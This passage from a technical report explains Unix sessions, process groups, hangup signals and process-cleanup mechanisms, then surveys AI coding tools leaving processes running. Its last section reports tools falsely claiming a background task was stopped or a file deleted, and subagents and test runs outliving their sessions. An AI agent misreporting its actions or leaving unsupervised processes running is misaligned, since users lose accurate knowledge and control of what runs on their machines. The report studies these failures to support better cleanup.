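A session can have only one controlling terminal, which can control only that session. The session leader that connected to the terminal, normally the shell, is the controlling process. At most one process group in the session is in the foreground at a time. That group can read what the user types, and it receives the signals that certain keys produce, such as SIGINT for Ctrl-C and SIGTSTP for Ctrl-Z, which suspends a program.

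The session's other groups are in the background. If a background process tries to read from the terminal, the kernel normally sends its whole group SIGTTIN, which stops the group until the user brings it to the foreground. Background processes can usually write to the terminal, so their output can appear in the middle of what the user is typing.

### A session with three jobs

Suppose the user of shell 4100 has typed three commands. The first is the `sort` from the earlier example, running in the background. The second is `backup.sh`, a script that runs `tar`, and the user has suspended it with Ctrl-Z. The third is a foreground pipeline that watches a log file for errors.

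| PID | Program | PPID | Process group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4100 | shell | 4012 | 4100 | waiting for the pipeline |
| 4127 | `sort` | 4100 | 4127 | running in the background |
| 4135 | `backup.sh` | 4100 | 4135 | stopped |
| 4136 | `tar` | 4135 | 4135 | stopped |
| 4150 | `tail -f server.log` | 4100 | 4150 | in the foreground |
| 4151 | `grep error` | 4100 | 4150 | in the foreground |

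All six belong to session 4100, which the shell leads. The terminal program, process 4012, belongs to a different session.

### A dropped phone line

SIGHUP dates from the time when people connected terminals to computers by modem over telephone lines. If the caller hung up or the line failed, the programs on the computer no longer had a user. POSIX still describes this event as a "modem disconnect". Today the signal is usually caused by a closed terminal window or a lost connection to a remote machine.

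A dropped line also left programs attached to a terminal that someone else might use next. Lennert (1986), in *mod.std.unix P1003 job control proposal*, compared how the two main branches of Unix handled this. In AT&T's System V, everything a user started during a login normally shared one process group, and the kernel sent SIGHUP to the whole group when the login shell died. Berkeley's 4.2BSD had job control, and its shells gave each command its own process group. 4.2BSD didn't send SIGHUP when the login shell died, but did so later, when it prepared the terminal for the next login.

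Under 4.2BSD, a foreground program could keep running after its login shell died and stay attached to the terminal. The next user's login shell then joined the old program's group, and signals from that user's keyboard could reach the old program.

POSIX combined the two designs. Its session resembles a System V process group, and its process group resembles a Berkeley one. Its hangup rules also come from both.

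### Three events that send SIGHUP

The kernel sends SIGHUP in three situations, which people often confuse:

- **The terminal disconnects.** The kernel signals the controlling process.
- **The controlling process dies.** The kernel signals every process in the foreground group.
- **A process group becomes orphaned while one of its members is stopped.** The kernel sends every member SIGHUP and then SIGCONT.

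They are easy to confuse because one can cause the next. A disconnection may kill the shell, and the shell's death may orphan a stopped group. The table applies them to the example session, assuming every program except the shell keeps the default action for SIGHUP.

| What happens | Shell | `sort` | `backup.sh` and `tar` | `tail` and `grep` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The terminal disconnects and the shell is Bash | dies | dies | die | die |
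| The terminal disconnects and the shell is dash | dies | lives | die | die |
| Someone kills the shell with SIGKILL | dies | lives | die | die |
| Someone kills `backup.sh` with SIGKILL | lives | lives | die | live |

### When the terminal disconnects

In this case, the kernel signals only the controlling process, shell 4100. Under The Open Group's POSIX terminal rules, the signal ends that process unless the process has arranged to handle it differently.

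An interactive Bash, the usual shell on Linux, resends SIGHUP to all its jobs before it exits, according to GNU's *3.7.6 Signals*, a page of the Bash manual. It also sends SIGCONT to stopped jobs so that they can act on the hangup. The resent SIGHUP kills `sort`, although the kernel never signalled it. The user can exempt a job beforehand with `disown`.

Other shells leave the signalling to the kernel. According to a code comment in a patch from libreCMC, an operating system for routers, ash and dash have no SIGHUP handler. If shell 4100 is dash, SIGHUP kills it. The kernel then signals the foreground group, because the controlling process has died, and the suspended backup, because its group is now orphaned and stopped. Neither rule applies to `sort`, so it keeps running.

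According to the same comment, Bash signals whole process groups, not individual processes. If the user runs an AI orchestrator from Bash and closes the window, a subagent process in the orchestrator's group gets SIGHUP when the orchestrator does. A subagent that the orchestrator has put in a separate group doesn't get the signal, because Bash has no job for that group.

A program that ignores SIGHUP can still detect the disconnection, because its next read from the terminal returns end-of-file or an error, and its writes fail.

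### When the controlling process dies

Running `kill 4100` may not kill shell 4100, because an interactive Bash ignores SIGTERM. SIGKILL works, but Bash then can't pass any signal on to its jobs. The kernel then sends SIGHUP to the foreground group, which kills `tail` and `grep`, and releases the terminal for another session. Kerrisk's *disc_SIGHUP.c* demonstrates that the foreground group can get SIGHUP after a disconnection without a shell's help. The user starts the program with `exec`, so that it replaces the shell, and then closes the window. Every process in the foreground group still gets SIGHUP.

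A running background job such as `sort` survives when the user logs out by typing `exit`, but would die if the user closed the window instead. The user needs a prompt to type `exit`, so the shell is in the foreground and is usually the only member of its process group. The kernel's SIGHUP then reaches no other process. Bash's `huponexit` option removes part of this difference by making an interactive login shell send SIGHUP to all its jobs when it exits.

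On System V, background jobs also received SIGHUP at logout, because all the processes in a login shared one process group. Only a program that caught or ignored the signal, such as one started with `nohup`, could continue.

### When a stopped group becomes orphaned

The standard defines a process group as orphaned when no member has a parent that is in the same session but outside the group. For a job, the shell is normally such a parent, and it can resume the job if the job stops.

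In the example session, the shell is that parent for all three jobs, so none of their groups is orphaned. The shell's own group has been orphaned from the start, because the shell's parent is the terminal program, which is in another session. This does the shell no harm, because being orphaned does not by itself cause a signal.

Now suppose someone kills `backup.sh` with SIGKILL while it and `tar` are suspended. The kernel gives `tar` a new parent in another session. The shell is still alive, but it has no child left in group 4135, so the group is orphaned. `tar` is stopped, and the shell no longer has any information about the group that it could use to resume `tar`. According to the notes in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, such a process would "languish forever" without a special rule.

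The rule therefore makes the kernel send SIGHUP, followed by SIGCONT, to every member of the newly orphaned group. SIGCONT is necessary because a stopped process can't act on SIGHUP until something resumes it. `tar` resumes, and SIGHUP terminates it unless it catches or ignores the signal.

The same thing happens if the shell dies instead, because the group then loses its outside parent. This is why the suspended backup ends in the second and third rows of the table.

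When a process group becomes orphaned, one stopped member is enough for the whole group to get a hangup signal. Kerrisk's short program *pgsjc/orphaned_pgrp_SIGHUP.c* demonstrates this. It creates some children in its own group, waits three seconds and exits, which orphans the group while the user's shell is still running. If one child has stopped itself and another is waiting, both get SIGHUP and SIGCONT. If both are waiting, they get neither signal and remain until a 60-second alarm ends them.

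4.2BSD had a narrower version of this rule that applied only to the stopped children of the exiting process. Lennert writes that the kernel killed them with SIGKILL, but according to the POSIX notes it sent them SIGHUP followed by SIGCONT. POSIX extended the rule to the whole process group at once.

A process can also orphan a group by moving to another group or session. POSIX doesn't require any signals in that case, on the grounds that a program that does this is written to handle job control, whereas a program that isn't can still orphan a group by dying.

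A subreaper can prevent the rule from applying. If the process that adopts `tar` is in the same session but a different group, `tar`'s group isn't orphaned under the definition, and the kernel sends no signal. `tar` then stays stopped until something sends it SIGCONT. A harness that registers as a subreaper inside the user's session would therefore have to look for stopped processes among those it adopts and resume or end them itself.

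### What an orphaned group can no longer do

The signals come only once, when the group becomes orphaned, but the group stays orphaned afterward. In a discussion of the Linux code, kernel developer Roland (2008) pointed out that the terminal stop signals (SIGTSTP, SIGTTIN and SIGTTOU) cannot stop a member of an orphaned group, whoever sends them.

SIGSTOP can still stop a process whose group is already orphaned. Nothing then sends the process SIGCONT automatically, so it can stay stopped forever.

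A background process in an orphaned group also gets an error when it tries to read from the terminal, instead of the SIGTTIN that would normally suspend it. An orphaned subagent that asks its user a question at the terminal will therefore get a read error rather than pause until someone answers.

### The GNU manual's broader rule

The manual for the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use to make requests of the kernel, gives a different version of the rule. Its page *Orphaned Process Groups* says that when a group becomes orphaned, "its processes are sent a SIGHUP signal", without requiring that any of them be stopped. The current version of the page has the same wording. If this were right, `sort` would die whenever shell 4100 did.

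The broader version is wrong for Linux and for POSIX. It also contradicts the manual's own page on process termination, which includes the condition in a copy hosted by Linuxtopia. Linux man-pages' *setpgid(2)*, in a version from July 2026, includes it too, and Kerrisk's program shows the difference. A harness developer who relied on the broader wording would expect running subagents to get a hangup signal when the orchestrator's death orphans their group, but they don't.

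### The HP-UX puzzle

In February 1991, a programmer at the Technical Research Centre of Finland ran into this rule without recognizing it. *Strange signal/process group feature in HP-UX* (Lillqvist, 1991) describes a long-running program that started several children on Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix. If someone stopped one child with SIGSTOP and then killed another with SIGKILL, the stopped child started running again.

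Lillqvist posted a test program that reproduced this. It started five children, stopped one at random, waited 13 seconds and killed another. A similar program on Ultrix, another Unix system, didn't show the effect.

The explanation followed twelve days later in *POSIX orphaned process groups* (1991). The long-running program had detached itself from its terminal, as background services often do. Its first process called `setsid`, started a second process to do the real work, and exited. The first process's parent was in another session, so under the definition the new group was orphaned from the moment it was created. HP-UX's manual limited the hangup rule to newly orphaned groups. But according to the reply Lillqvist received, the kernel applied it whenever any member of an orphaned group exited, even if the group had been orphaned for hours. Killing one child therefore sent SIGHUP and SIGCONT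 to all the others.

Only the SIGCONT had a visible effect, because the program had been set to ignore SIGHUP and its children had inherited that setting. Without it, killing one child while another was stopped would have ended the whole group, including the process managing the others.

Lillqvist's solution was to keep the first process alive, waiting for the second, and to put the second and its children in their own process group. The second process then had a parent in the same session but outside its group, so the group was no longer orphaned.

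A harness that detaches itself with `setsid` also starts out in an orphaned group, and the processes it launches stay there unless it moves them. On a system that follows POSIX, killing one of these processes doesn't resume its siblings. But the terminal stop signals don't stop any of them, so the harness has to use SIGSTOP to pause a subagent.

### Ctrl-C and `kill`

Ctrl-C sends SIGINT to every process in the foreground group, which in the example session contains `tail` and `grep`. It doesn't reach the shell or the two background jobs, which are in other groups.

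`kill 4150` sends SIGTERM only to `tail`. `grep` exits soon afterward because its input has ended. To signal both processes, the user can put a minus sign before the group's number, as in `kill -- -4150`.

The difference is larger for a program with many descendants. If an orchestrator runs in the foreground and its subagents are processes in the same group, Ctrl-C sends SIGINT to all of them. Running `kill` with the orchestrator's PID signals only the orchestrator.

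A shell running a script normally has job control switched off, so the commands it starts stay in the shell's process group. Ctrl-C therefore reaches both the shell and the command it is waiting for. Bash waits for the command to end. If SIGINT killed it, Bash acts as though the user meant to interrupt the script too. If the command handled the signal and ended some other way, Bash continues with the script.

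Commands that such a script starts with `&` ignore SIGINT by default. Suppose a script starts five agents in the background with `claude -p` and then waits for them. When the user presses Ctrl-C, the signal goes to the whole process group, but each agent ignores it unless its harness has installed its own handler. The script may end and return the user to the prompt while all five agents keep working.

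### When an ordinary parent dies

Most parents are neither controlling processes nor the last process keeping a stopped group from being orphaned. Suppose a user starts an orchestrator from shell 4100 as process 4200, and it starts a subagent as process 4210 in the same group. If the orchestrator crashes, the terminal is still connected and the controlling process, the shell, is still alive. The crash orphans group 4200, but no member is stopped. None of the three events has occurred, so the kernel sends the subagent no signal unless the subagent has already requested one for its parent's death.

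The user sees the prompt return and may assume everything has ended. The shell has put itself back in the foreground, so Ctrl-C no longer reaches the subagent. The job has disappeared from the shell's list because the only process in it that the shell started is dead. If the user now closes the window, the kernel signals the shell, and Bash signals its remaining jobs, but neither signals group 4200, so the subagent can continue after the terminal is gone. To stop it with a signal, someone has to find its PID or group number and use `kill`. Signalling group 4200 still works even though process 4200 is dead, because the group lasts as long as the subagent is in it.

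## How can a process be made to outlive its parent, or to die with it?

A process outlives its parent by default, so keeping it running usually means protecting it from the hangup signal sent when its terminal closes. Making it die with its parent takes more setup.

In both cases, someone has to arrange the exception in advance. In 2016, systemd's developers tried to make killing a user's remaining processes at logout the default, but several large Linux distributions rejected the change.

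### Surviving a closed terminal

Suppose shell 4100 is Bash, and the user wants `sort` to finish after the window closes. If the user plans for this beforehand, the usual tool is `nohup`. The command `nohup sort names.txt > sorted.txt &` starts a process that sets itself to ignore SIGHUP, the hangup signal, and then calls `exec` to run `sort`. The setting remains in place after `exec`, so `sort` ignores SIGHUP too. If the program's output would otherwise go to the terminal, `nohup` sends it to the file `nohup.out`.

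If `sort` is already running, the user can type `disown`, which removes the job from Bash's list so that Bash doesn't pass SIGHUP on to it. `disown` doesn't change the process itself, so a SIGHUP from anywhere else still kills it, and any attempt to write to the closed terminal fails.

The `setsid` call goes further by moving the process into a new session with its own process group and no controlling terminal, so the old terminal's hangup rules and Ctrl-C no longer apply to it. The call fails if the process already leads a process group, as the first process of a shell job does. In that case, the `setsid` command forks first and lets the original process exit.

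| Method | What it changes | Why the closed window doesn't kill the program | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nohup` | The SIGHUP setting | The program ignores the signal | A program that sets its own SIGHUP handler undoes it |
| `disown` | Bash's list of jobs | Bash doesn't send the signal | The program may still depend on the terminal for input or output |
| `setsid` | Session, process group and controlling terminal | The program no longer belongs to the terminal's session | The program can acquire a new terminal by accident |

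A daemon, which is a background service with no terminal, traditionally avoids that last weakness by forking twice. If the shell starts a backup service as process 4160, the steps are:

1. Process 4160 forks 4161 and exits. The shell prints its prompt, and the kernel gives 4161 a new parent. Because 4161 doesn't lead a process group, it can call `setsid`.
2. Process 4161 calls `setsid` and becomes the leader of a new session. Signals from the old terminal no longer reach it.
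3. Process 4161 forks 4162 and exits. On Linux, a session leader that opens a terminal device can acquire it as a controlling terminal, but other members of the session can't. Process 4162 isn't the leader, so it can't expose itself to another hangup this way.
4. Process 4162 moves to the root directory, so that it doesn't keep a removable disk in use, and connects its input and output to `/dev/null`, a device that discards whatever programs write to it.

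A daemon has no terminal to lose, so many daemons respond to SIGHUP by rereading their configuration instead of stopping.

Users who want to return to a program later often run it inside `screen` or `tmux`. These tools start a detached server that gives the program its own terminal. Closing the window disconnects only the user's view of that terminal, so the program gets no hangup signal.

### A signal on the parent's death

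On Linux, a process can call `prctl` with the option `PR_SET_PDEATHSIG` to choose a signal that the kernel will send it when its parent dies. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* (2026), the setting normally survives `exec`, so a launcher can fork, make the call in the child and then run a program that wasn't written to use it.

This can go wrong in three ways. First, the "parent" is the thread that created the child, not the whole process. If an orchestrator starts a subagent from a short-lived thread, the subagent gets the signal when that thread ends, even if the orchestrator is still running. The launcher should start the child from a thread that lasts as long as the process.

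Second, a child of the process doesn't inherit the setting, so a subagent may die with its orchestrator while a test suite the subagent started keeps running. The kernel also clears the setting when a process changes its effective user or group ID, or runs a program that gains privileges.

Third, the parent may die before the child makes the request, in which case the kernel sends no signal. To catch this, the child calls `prctl`, then compares `getppid` with the PID its parent stored before forking, and exits if they differ. If the child checked before calling `prctl`, the parent could die unnoticed between the two steps.

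### A child tied to a file descriptor

Linux 7.1 added a way for a parent to specify, when it creates a child, that the child should die with it. *As ye clone(), so shall ye AUTOREAP* (Corbet, 2026) describes the proposal by kernel developer Christian Brauner. The parent creates the child with the `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` flag and gets back a pidfd for it. When that pidfd closes, the kernel sends the child SIGKILL. The kernel closes a process's files however the process dies, so a crash has the same effect as a deliberate close. Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.1 Officially Released with New NTFS Driver* (2026) dates the 7.1 release to June 14.

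Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected to an early version because it let users kill setuid programs, which run with the privileges of the program file's owner, often the administrator. A user could time the kill to interrupt a privileged program during a sensitive operation. Another kernel developer, Ted Ts'o, suggested sending SIGHUP, then SIGTERM after a delay, and SIGKILL only if the program hadn't exited.

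In *Merge patch series "pidfd"*, Brauner explains the rules the kernel adopted. The parent must either have administrative privileges or start the child with a flag that stops it from gaining new privileges. The kernel still sends only SIGKILL. A coding agent started by an ordinary user under these rules couldn't use `sudo`, and it would have no time to finish writing a file when killed.

The flag also requires automatic reaping, since a parent that has crashed can't collect an exit status. A parent that is still alive can read the status through the pidfd. The kernel kills the child only when the last copy of the original pidfd closes, so if the parent has forked another process that still holds a copy, the child keeps running until that process closes it too. The flag covers only that child, whose own children survive unless something else ends them.

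### Pipes and polling

On any Unix system, the parent can give the child the reading end of a pipe and keep the only writing end. The parent never has to write anything. When it dies, the child's next read returns end-of-file, and the child can clean up and exit.

A child that detects its parent's death by waiting for end-of-file on a pipe won't receive it while any other process holds the write end open. `fork` copies open file descriptors, so the child has to close its own copy of the write end, and children that the parent starts later may hold copies as well. If an orchestrator starts five subagents without making sure these copies are closed, each subagent can hold open a pipe that another is watching, and none of them will receive end-of-file when the orchestrator dies.

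A pipe can also carry a message, which lets a subagent tell a crash from a deliberate stop. When the user cancels a task, the orchestrator could write "stop" to the pipe before exiting. End-of-file without that message would mean the orchestrator had crashed, and the subagent could then finish its work.

A child can instead call `getppid` at intervals and exit when the returned ID changes. This needs no shared files, but the child can keep working until the next check. Both methods depend on the child's own code, so neither stops a program that never reads the pipe or checks its parent, or one that hangs before doing so.

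### Process groups and processx

A parent can send SIGKILL to a whole process group to stop children that don't cooperate. processx, a package for starting programs from the statistical language R, does this by default. Each child calls `setsid` right after `fork`, which gives it its own group. When R garbage-collects the object representing the child, processx kills the group.

This fails in two cases. If R itself crashes, no code is left to send the signal. And if a descendant has called `setsid`, it is no longer in the group. Processx makes every child call `setsid`, so if a processx child uses processx to start its own children, the original kill won't reach them.

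To find descendants that have moved, processx can optionally put a random marker in the child's environment variables, which every descendant normally inherits. During cleanup, processx searches all running processes for the marker and kills those that have it, even if their parents are dead. The search misses any program that clears its environment. On macOS, security restrictions may prevent processx from reading other programs' variables, so the search can miss processes without reporting an error.

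To clean up after a crash, processx can start a supervisor, a separate program that checks every 200 milliseconds whether R is still running. If R has died, the supervisor sends SIGTERM to each registered child, waits up to 5 seconds and sends SIGKILL to any that remain. A child that ignores SIGTERM can therefore outlive R by a little over 5 seconds. The supervisor works on Linux, macOS and Windows, but it covers only the registered processes, not their descendants, and it can itself be killed.

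processx offers the parent-death signal on Linux as well, and recommends it there for surviving crashes of R because it needs no extra process. On Windows, the default is already safe against crashes. processx puts its children in a job object, a kernel-managed set of processes, and configures it so that the kernel kills them all when R's handle to the job closes.

### Ray's two kinds of cleanup

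Ray is a system for running Python programs across many machines. On each machine, a manager called the raylet starts worker processes to run user code, which can start processes of its own. If a worker crashes, its child processes may keep holding GPU memory that the next job needs.

One method in Ray's *Lifetimes of user-spawned processes* uses subreapers. The raylet registers as a subreaper and keeps a list of the workers it has started. When a worker dies, the raylet adopts its children and, because they aren't on the list, kills them with SIGKILL. Their own children are then orphaned, adopted and killed in the same way, until no descendants are left. The raylet kills these processes within 10 seconds of the worker's death.

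This could also kill a process whose worker is still alive. Suppose a worker starts process A, A starts B, and A exits normally. The raylet would then adopt B and kill it. Ray prevents this by making each worker a subreaper too, so the worker adopts B and leaves it running. If the worker later dies, the raylet adopts B and kills it.

Ray's subreaper feature is off by default and is now deprecated. The preferred method puts each worker in its own process group and kills that group when the worker exits. An earlier version of Ray's *Lifetimes of a User-Spawn Process* listed this method as off by default, but it is now on. Unlike the subreaper, it works on macOS, but it doesn't kill a process that has called `setsid`.

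Ray treats a `setsid` call as a deliberate request to leave the process alone, which it may not be. A library that puts each child in a new session for its own cleanup, as processx does, would also remove those children from Ray's session. If the worker then crashed, the library's cleanup code wouldn't run and Ray's kill would miss the children. With the subreaper method, `setsid` makes no difference, because adoption depends on a process's parent rather than its group. Ray's documentation describes all of this as a last resort that doesn't replace proper process management.

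### Control groups

A Linux control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the kernel tracks together, often to limit their memory or processor time. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup. It stays there if it forks, calls `setsid` or loses its parent, so a daemon can't leave its cgroup by double forking. A process can leave only by moving to another cgroup, which requires permission to change the cgroups involved.

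Brauner (2021) documented a file called `cgroup.kill`. Writing "1" to it sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup and in any cgroups below it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this also handles processes that fork during the operation. A program that lists PIDs and kills them one at a time can miss a child created after it made the list.

The kernel doesn't write to `cgroup.kill` when a parent dies, so a supervisor outside the cgroup has to notice the death and do it. As with the new pidfd flag, the processes get no chance to clean up, so a careful supervisor would send SIGTERM first and use `cgroup.kill` for whatever remains. When a PID namespace's init dies, the kernel kills every other process in that namespace without needing a supervisor, but it doesn't kill processes outside the namespace.

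A cgroup is the safer choice on Linux for a harness that runs arbitrary commands. The other methods depend on the child's cooperation or can miss processes that detach, and an agent may well start a development server that detaches.

### The dispute over KillUserProcesses

Because systemd puts each login session in a cgroup, it can find everything a user started there, including programs that have detached. The `KillUserProcesses` setting in its login manager, systemd-logind, ends these processes at logout, first with SIGTERM and then with SIGKILL. In May 2016, version 230 changed the default from "no" to "yes". Intentionally long-running processes would then need "additional steps" to survive, according to the announcement quoted in systemd-devel's *systemd v230*.

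Ignoring SIGHUP or forking twice was no longer enough. A user had to start the program outside the session's cgroup, for example with `systemd-run --user --scope`, which places it under the user's own systemd instance. By default, that instance also stops once the user has logged out of every session. To keep it running, the user has to turn on a setting called lingering.

*KillUserProcesses=yes by default*, Jędrzejewski-Szmek's proposal to Fedora, made the fullest case for the change. Leftover processes waste memory and can hold on to devices, such as a sound card that the next user needs. They can also keep other services running, so that logging out and back in doesn't give the user a clean start. The proposal admitted that the change broke "a long-standing UNIX tradition", but argued that the tradition arose only because early systems couldn't track sessions reliably and so couldn't end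 every process in a session. Most people expect logging out to end their programs, and experienced users could still request an exception.

In the 2016 Fedora mailing-list debate, Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, also argued on security grounds that users shouldn't be able to keep using a machine's resources after logout, whether through a bug or on purpose. No scheme that relies on programs to behave well can enforce this.

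Opponents mostly accepted the option but objected to turning it on by default. Guus Sliepen, whose Debian bug report WLUG quotes, pointed out that users could no longer start `screen` or `tmux`, log out and expect to return to their session. Gerd Hoffmann told the Fedora list that administrators should have the switch but that defaulting to "deny" was rude. Paul Wouters argued in another Fedora thread that developers should fix badly written programs, since systemd can't determine what a user intends. Jędrzejewski-Szmek replied by calling one-by-one fixes a game of whack-a-mole.

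Another participant on the Fedora list objected to the security argument on the grounds that if `tmux` can arrange to survive, so can a program that sends spam. The objection was sound for the default configuration. According to the release note, as quoted on the Fedora list, users could turn on lingering for themselves without authentication, so a malicious program running as one of those users could presumably do the same. Administrators could make the rule enforceable by forbidding this, but security would then depend on their policy as well as the new default.

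### What the distributions chose

Debian reversed the change within days, in a commit dated May 29 (Pitt, 2016, *Re-disable logind's KillUserProcesses option by default*). On June 8, *Disable KillUserProcesses for now* (Jędrzejewski-Szmek, 2016) restored the old default in Fedora's package while the project considered the proposal.

Fedora's engineering committee came close to adopting it. In the discussion, one commenter argued that anyone who types `nohup` or `disown` has already said clearly that the command should outlive its shell. A former system administrator defended the change for shared servers and especially for compute nodes, where staff spend time cleaning up processes that have escaped the job scheduler. The committee voted 7 to 0 for a plan that required `screen`, `tmux`, `nohup` and `disown` to work with the new default before Fedora could switch.

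That work wasn't finished in time. Jędrzejewski-Szmek asked for a postponement, citing other systemd bugs. Fedora closed the proposal in February 2019 without implementing it, according to the tracking record, *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* (Kurik, 2016).

systemd and the distributions still differ on the default. systemd's own manual page, *logind.conf(5)*, gave it as "yes" in January 2026. Arch Linux's copy, *LOGIND.CONF(5)*, gives "no", as does the manual page for Ubuntu 22.04.

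Keeping the old default can leave unwanted processes running after logout. In Debian's *Session logout doesn't TERMinate all processes* (2018), a developer explained that most desktop environments assume systemd's upstream setting and so leave processes behind on Debian. The blog post *Systemd Linger* (2026) describes the same problem on a computer used by people with little technical experience. Logging out and in again didn't fix a misbehaving desktop service, because the old copy was still running. The users had fewer problems after `KillUserProcesses` was turned on for that machine.

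Neither default suits every machine, because the harm from a wrong guess varies. Ending a process wrongly can destroy days of work, while sparing one wrongly usually wastes resources until someone notices. That favors survival on a personal server, where both mistakes affect only the owner. On a shared machine, leftover processes take resources from other people, which is a good reason to require permission to stay. The 2016 systemd change had a separate fault: it ignored requests users had already made. For decades, they had used `nohup` and `disown` to keep processes running after logout, but systemd began requiring a new kind of request before existing tools could make it.

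Software can also make such a request without the user's knowledge. In *Systemd Linger*, a friend of the author tested several programs for language models on the author's server, and the account ended up with lingering turned on. The author suspects that an install script turned it on, on the mistaken assumption that `nohup` needs it. The post adds that on Debian, lingering only starts a user's programs before login. That is true of programs run with `nohup`, but lingering also keeps a user's systemd services running after the last logout. If one of the scripts installed such a service, it had a practical reason to turn lingering on.

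## What do AI coding tools leave running when an agent stops?

AI coding tools mostly leave behind programs that their agents started, such as test runs, development servers and tool servers. Some also leave subagents running. Most of the evidence comes from users who found these processes on their own machines, but one controlled experiment compares three tools.

### A stop command that leaves the process running

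In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalents in AI agents of a list of mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Their experiment E12, published in October, tested whether Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 (Google's coding agent) can stop a background task by its ID.

Every run began in a fresh container without internet access. A script replaced the model and issued the tool's own tool calls, so the result depended on the harness rather than on the model's behavior. Li and colleagues ran the test five times per tool. They judged each run by what was in the container, including its process table, rather than by the tool's messages, which could be wrong. At one point in their experiments, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run.

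| Tool | How it stops a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The `TaskStop` tool, with the task's ID | It reports success and removes the task from its list, but the process keeps running under init |
| Codex CLI | Ctrl-C, sent to the task's terminal session | The task ends |
| Gemini CLI | No stop tool, only a list of background processes | The IDs in the list belong to wrapper shells, not to the programs doing the work |

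Claude Code's false report that a task has stopped is worse than an error message. The task is no longer on the list, so the agent has no ID to use for a second attempt to stop it and no reason to think one is needed. If the agent then restarts the task, two copies may write to the same files or compete for the same network port.

Li and colleagues tested one version of each tool and ran them all headless, meaning without the interactive interface. A tool may clean up differently when a user is at the terminal. Five failures in five runs are also statistically compatible with a failure rate as low as 57%, although chance has little effect on scripted runs. But the test was easy for the tools, because the harness was still running and had been told to stop the task. After a crash, there may be no harness left to clean up.

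Since October 14, when a user exits Claude Code, it tries to stop background commands gracefully, then force-kills any still running 1.5 seconds later (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, exiting in fullscreen mode could leave them running. The change does not apply when an agent calls `TaskStop` during a session, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed `TaskStop` itself.

### An ID for the wrong process

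Li and colleagues trace the unreliable stops to task IDs that identify a wrapper, usually a shell, that exists only to start another process.

Suppose an agent asks its harness to run `npm test > results.txt`. The harness starts a shell as process 4220 and records 4220 as the task. The shell then starts the tests as process 4221. When the agent stops the task, the harness signals only 4220. The shell dies, but the tests keep running and init adopts them. A harness that checks only 4220 will find it gone and report success.

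Programmers were killing the shell instead of the program it ran long before there were AI agents. nlopess (2006) reported that a PHP call meant to end a program killed only the shell around it and left the program in an endless loop. The problem disappeared when nlopess removed `2>&1`, which redirects error messages, from the command. This is probably because a shell with one simple command to run can `exec` it instead of forking, so the program takes over the shell's PID and receives the signal. Whether a stop works can therefore depend on how an agent writes a command, and agents often write long commands with several redirections.

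awschmeder (2026), in *fix(terminal): kill entire process group on Stop*, found the same fault in the coding agent Zoo Code. It starts commands through a JavaScript library called Execa, which can run them inside a shell. Killing that shell left commands such as `sleep 30` running. The proposed repair is to signal the whole process group, which works unless a descendant has moved to another group.

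Pressing Ctrl-C in Codex CLI avoids the problem in a similar way, because the signal reaches both the wrapper and the program. A program that ignores SIGINT would still keep running.

Li and colleagues recommend a task ID that covers a process and all its descendants, and a harness that verifies each stop. On Linux, a cgroup could provide the task ID.

### Orphans after a stop or a closed window

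The rest of the evidence is user reports from forums and issue trackers. These reports show that a problem can happen but not how often it does, because few people post about a program that exited cleanly. Users also tend to call every leftover process an orphan, but the remedy depends on whether its parent process is dead.

The 2025 forum report *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* describes a repeatable test in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user asked the agent to run `sleep 300` and then pressed the stop button. Before the stop, `pstree`, a command that displays processes under their parents, showed `sleep` under Cursor. Afterward, `sleep` was still running, but it was under systemd because its parent had died. The user worried about two builds running at once in the same project and asked why Cursor didn't give each command its own cgroup. A version of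 Cursor released a week later had the same problem.

In May 2026, another Cursor user found four test runs that had been going for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core. According to *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, the runs continued after the user closed the editor, and no terminal panel showed them. The agent's commands ran inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), where the processes' new parent was a program called `/init` with PID 2662, so a check for PPID 1 would have missed all four.

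At least one of the leftover command lines began with `kill` and a PID, followed by a new `bun test` command, so the agent had apparently tried to kill a hung test before starting the next. Cursor replied that this was a known bug. The wrapper that confines the agent's commands to a sandbox can hang while starting, and when the agent retries, Cursor doesn't clean up the earlier attempt. Cursor suggested switching to an older terminal tool that doesn't use the wrapper, but this also removes the sandbox's protection.

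Closing a terminal window can also leave orphans, though users might expect the hangup signal to end those processes. shjeong92 (2026) describes this problem in opencode, an open-source coding agent, in *fix(cli): handle SIGHUP to prevent orphaned processes on terminal close*. One commenter reported 68 leftover opencode processes, most at least a week old. Together they held more than 8 GB of memory and used 10 to 15% of the processor while idle.

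shjeong92 explains that opencode has no handler for SIGHUP and therefore ignores it. This gets the rule backward, because SIGHUP kills by default. The pull request's own tests point the same way. Without the fix, a process that received SIGHUP ended with status 129, the usual shell code for death by signal 1, which is SIGHUP. The surviving processes probably never received the signal, or had inherited a setting to ignore it. A new handler would help only with an inherited setting.

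The proposal also makes opencode's worker check whether its parent has died, a check that doesn't depend on SIGHUP. The first version sent signal 0 to the parent's PID at intervals. A reviewer pointed out that another process could reuse the PID after the parent died, so shjeong92 changed the worker to check whether its PPID had become 1. That works on macOS but can fail on Linux, where a subreaper may adopt the worker instead of PID 1.

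### Leftover subagents

In some reports, the subagents themselves are left running. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends* summarizes a report about Claude Code on Linux. The subagents ran as separate `claude --resume` processes and kept running after the parent session crashed, timed out, received Ctrl-C or exited. They reportedly accumulated and used a lot of memory, but the summary gives no count. It also attributes the problem to the configuration of a different product, OpenClaw, so its diagnosis isn't reliable.

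Its suggested cleanup is `pkill -f "claude.*--resume"`, which signals every process whose command line matches that pattern. This would stop the leftover subagents, but also any conversation the user had resumed in another window.

The terminal in which Claude Code runs can also affect whether its processes exit. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), a user reported that Claude Code processes built up when subagents ran in Cursor's terminal. Cursor replied that if the same setup worked in the Mac's own terminal, the fault probably lay in how Cursor's terminal manages processes.

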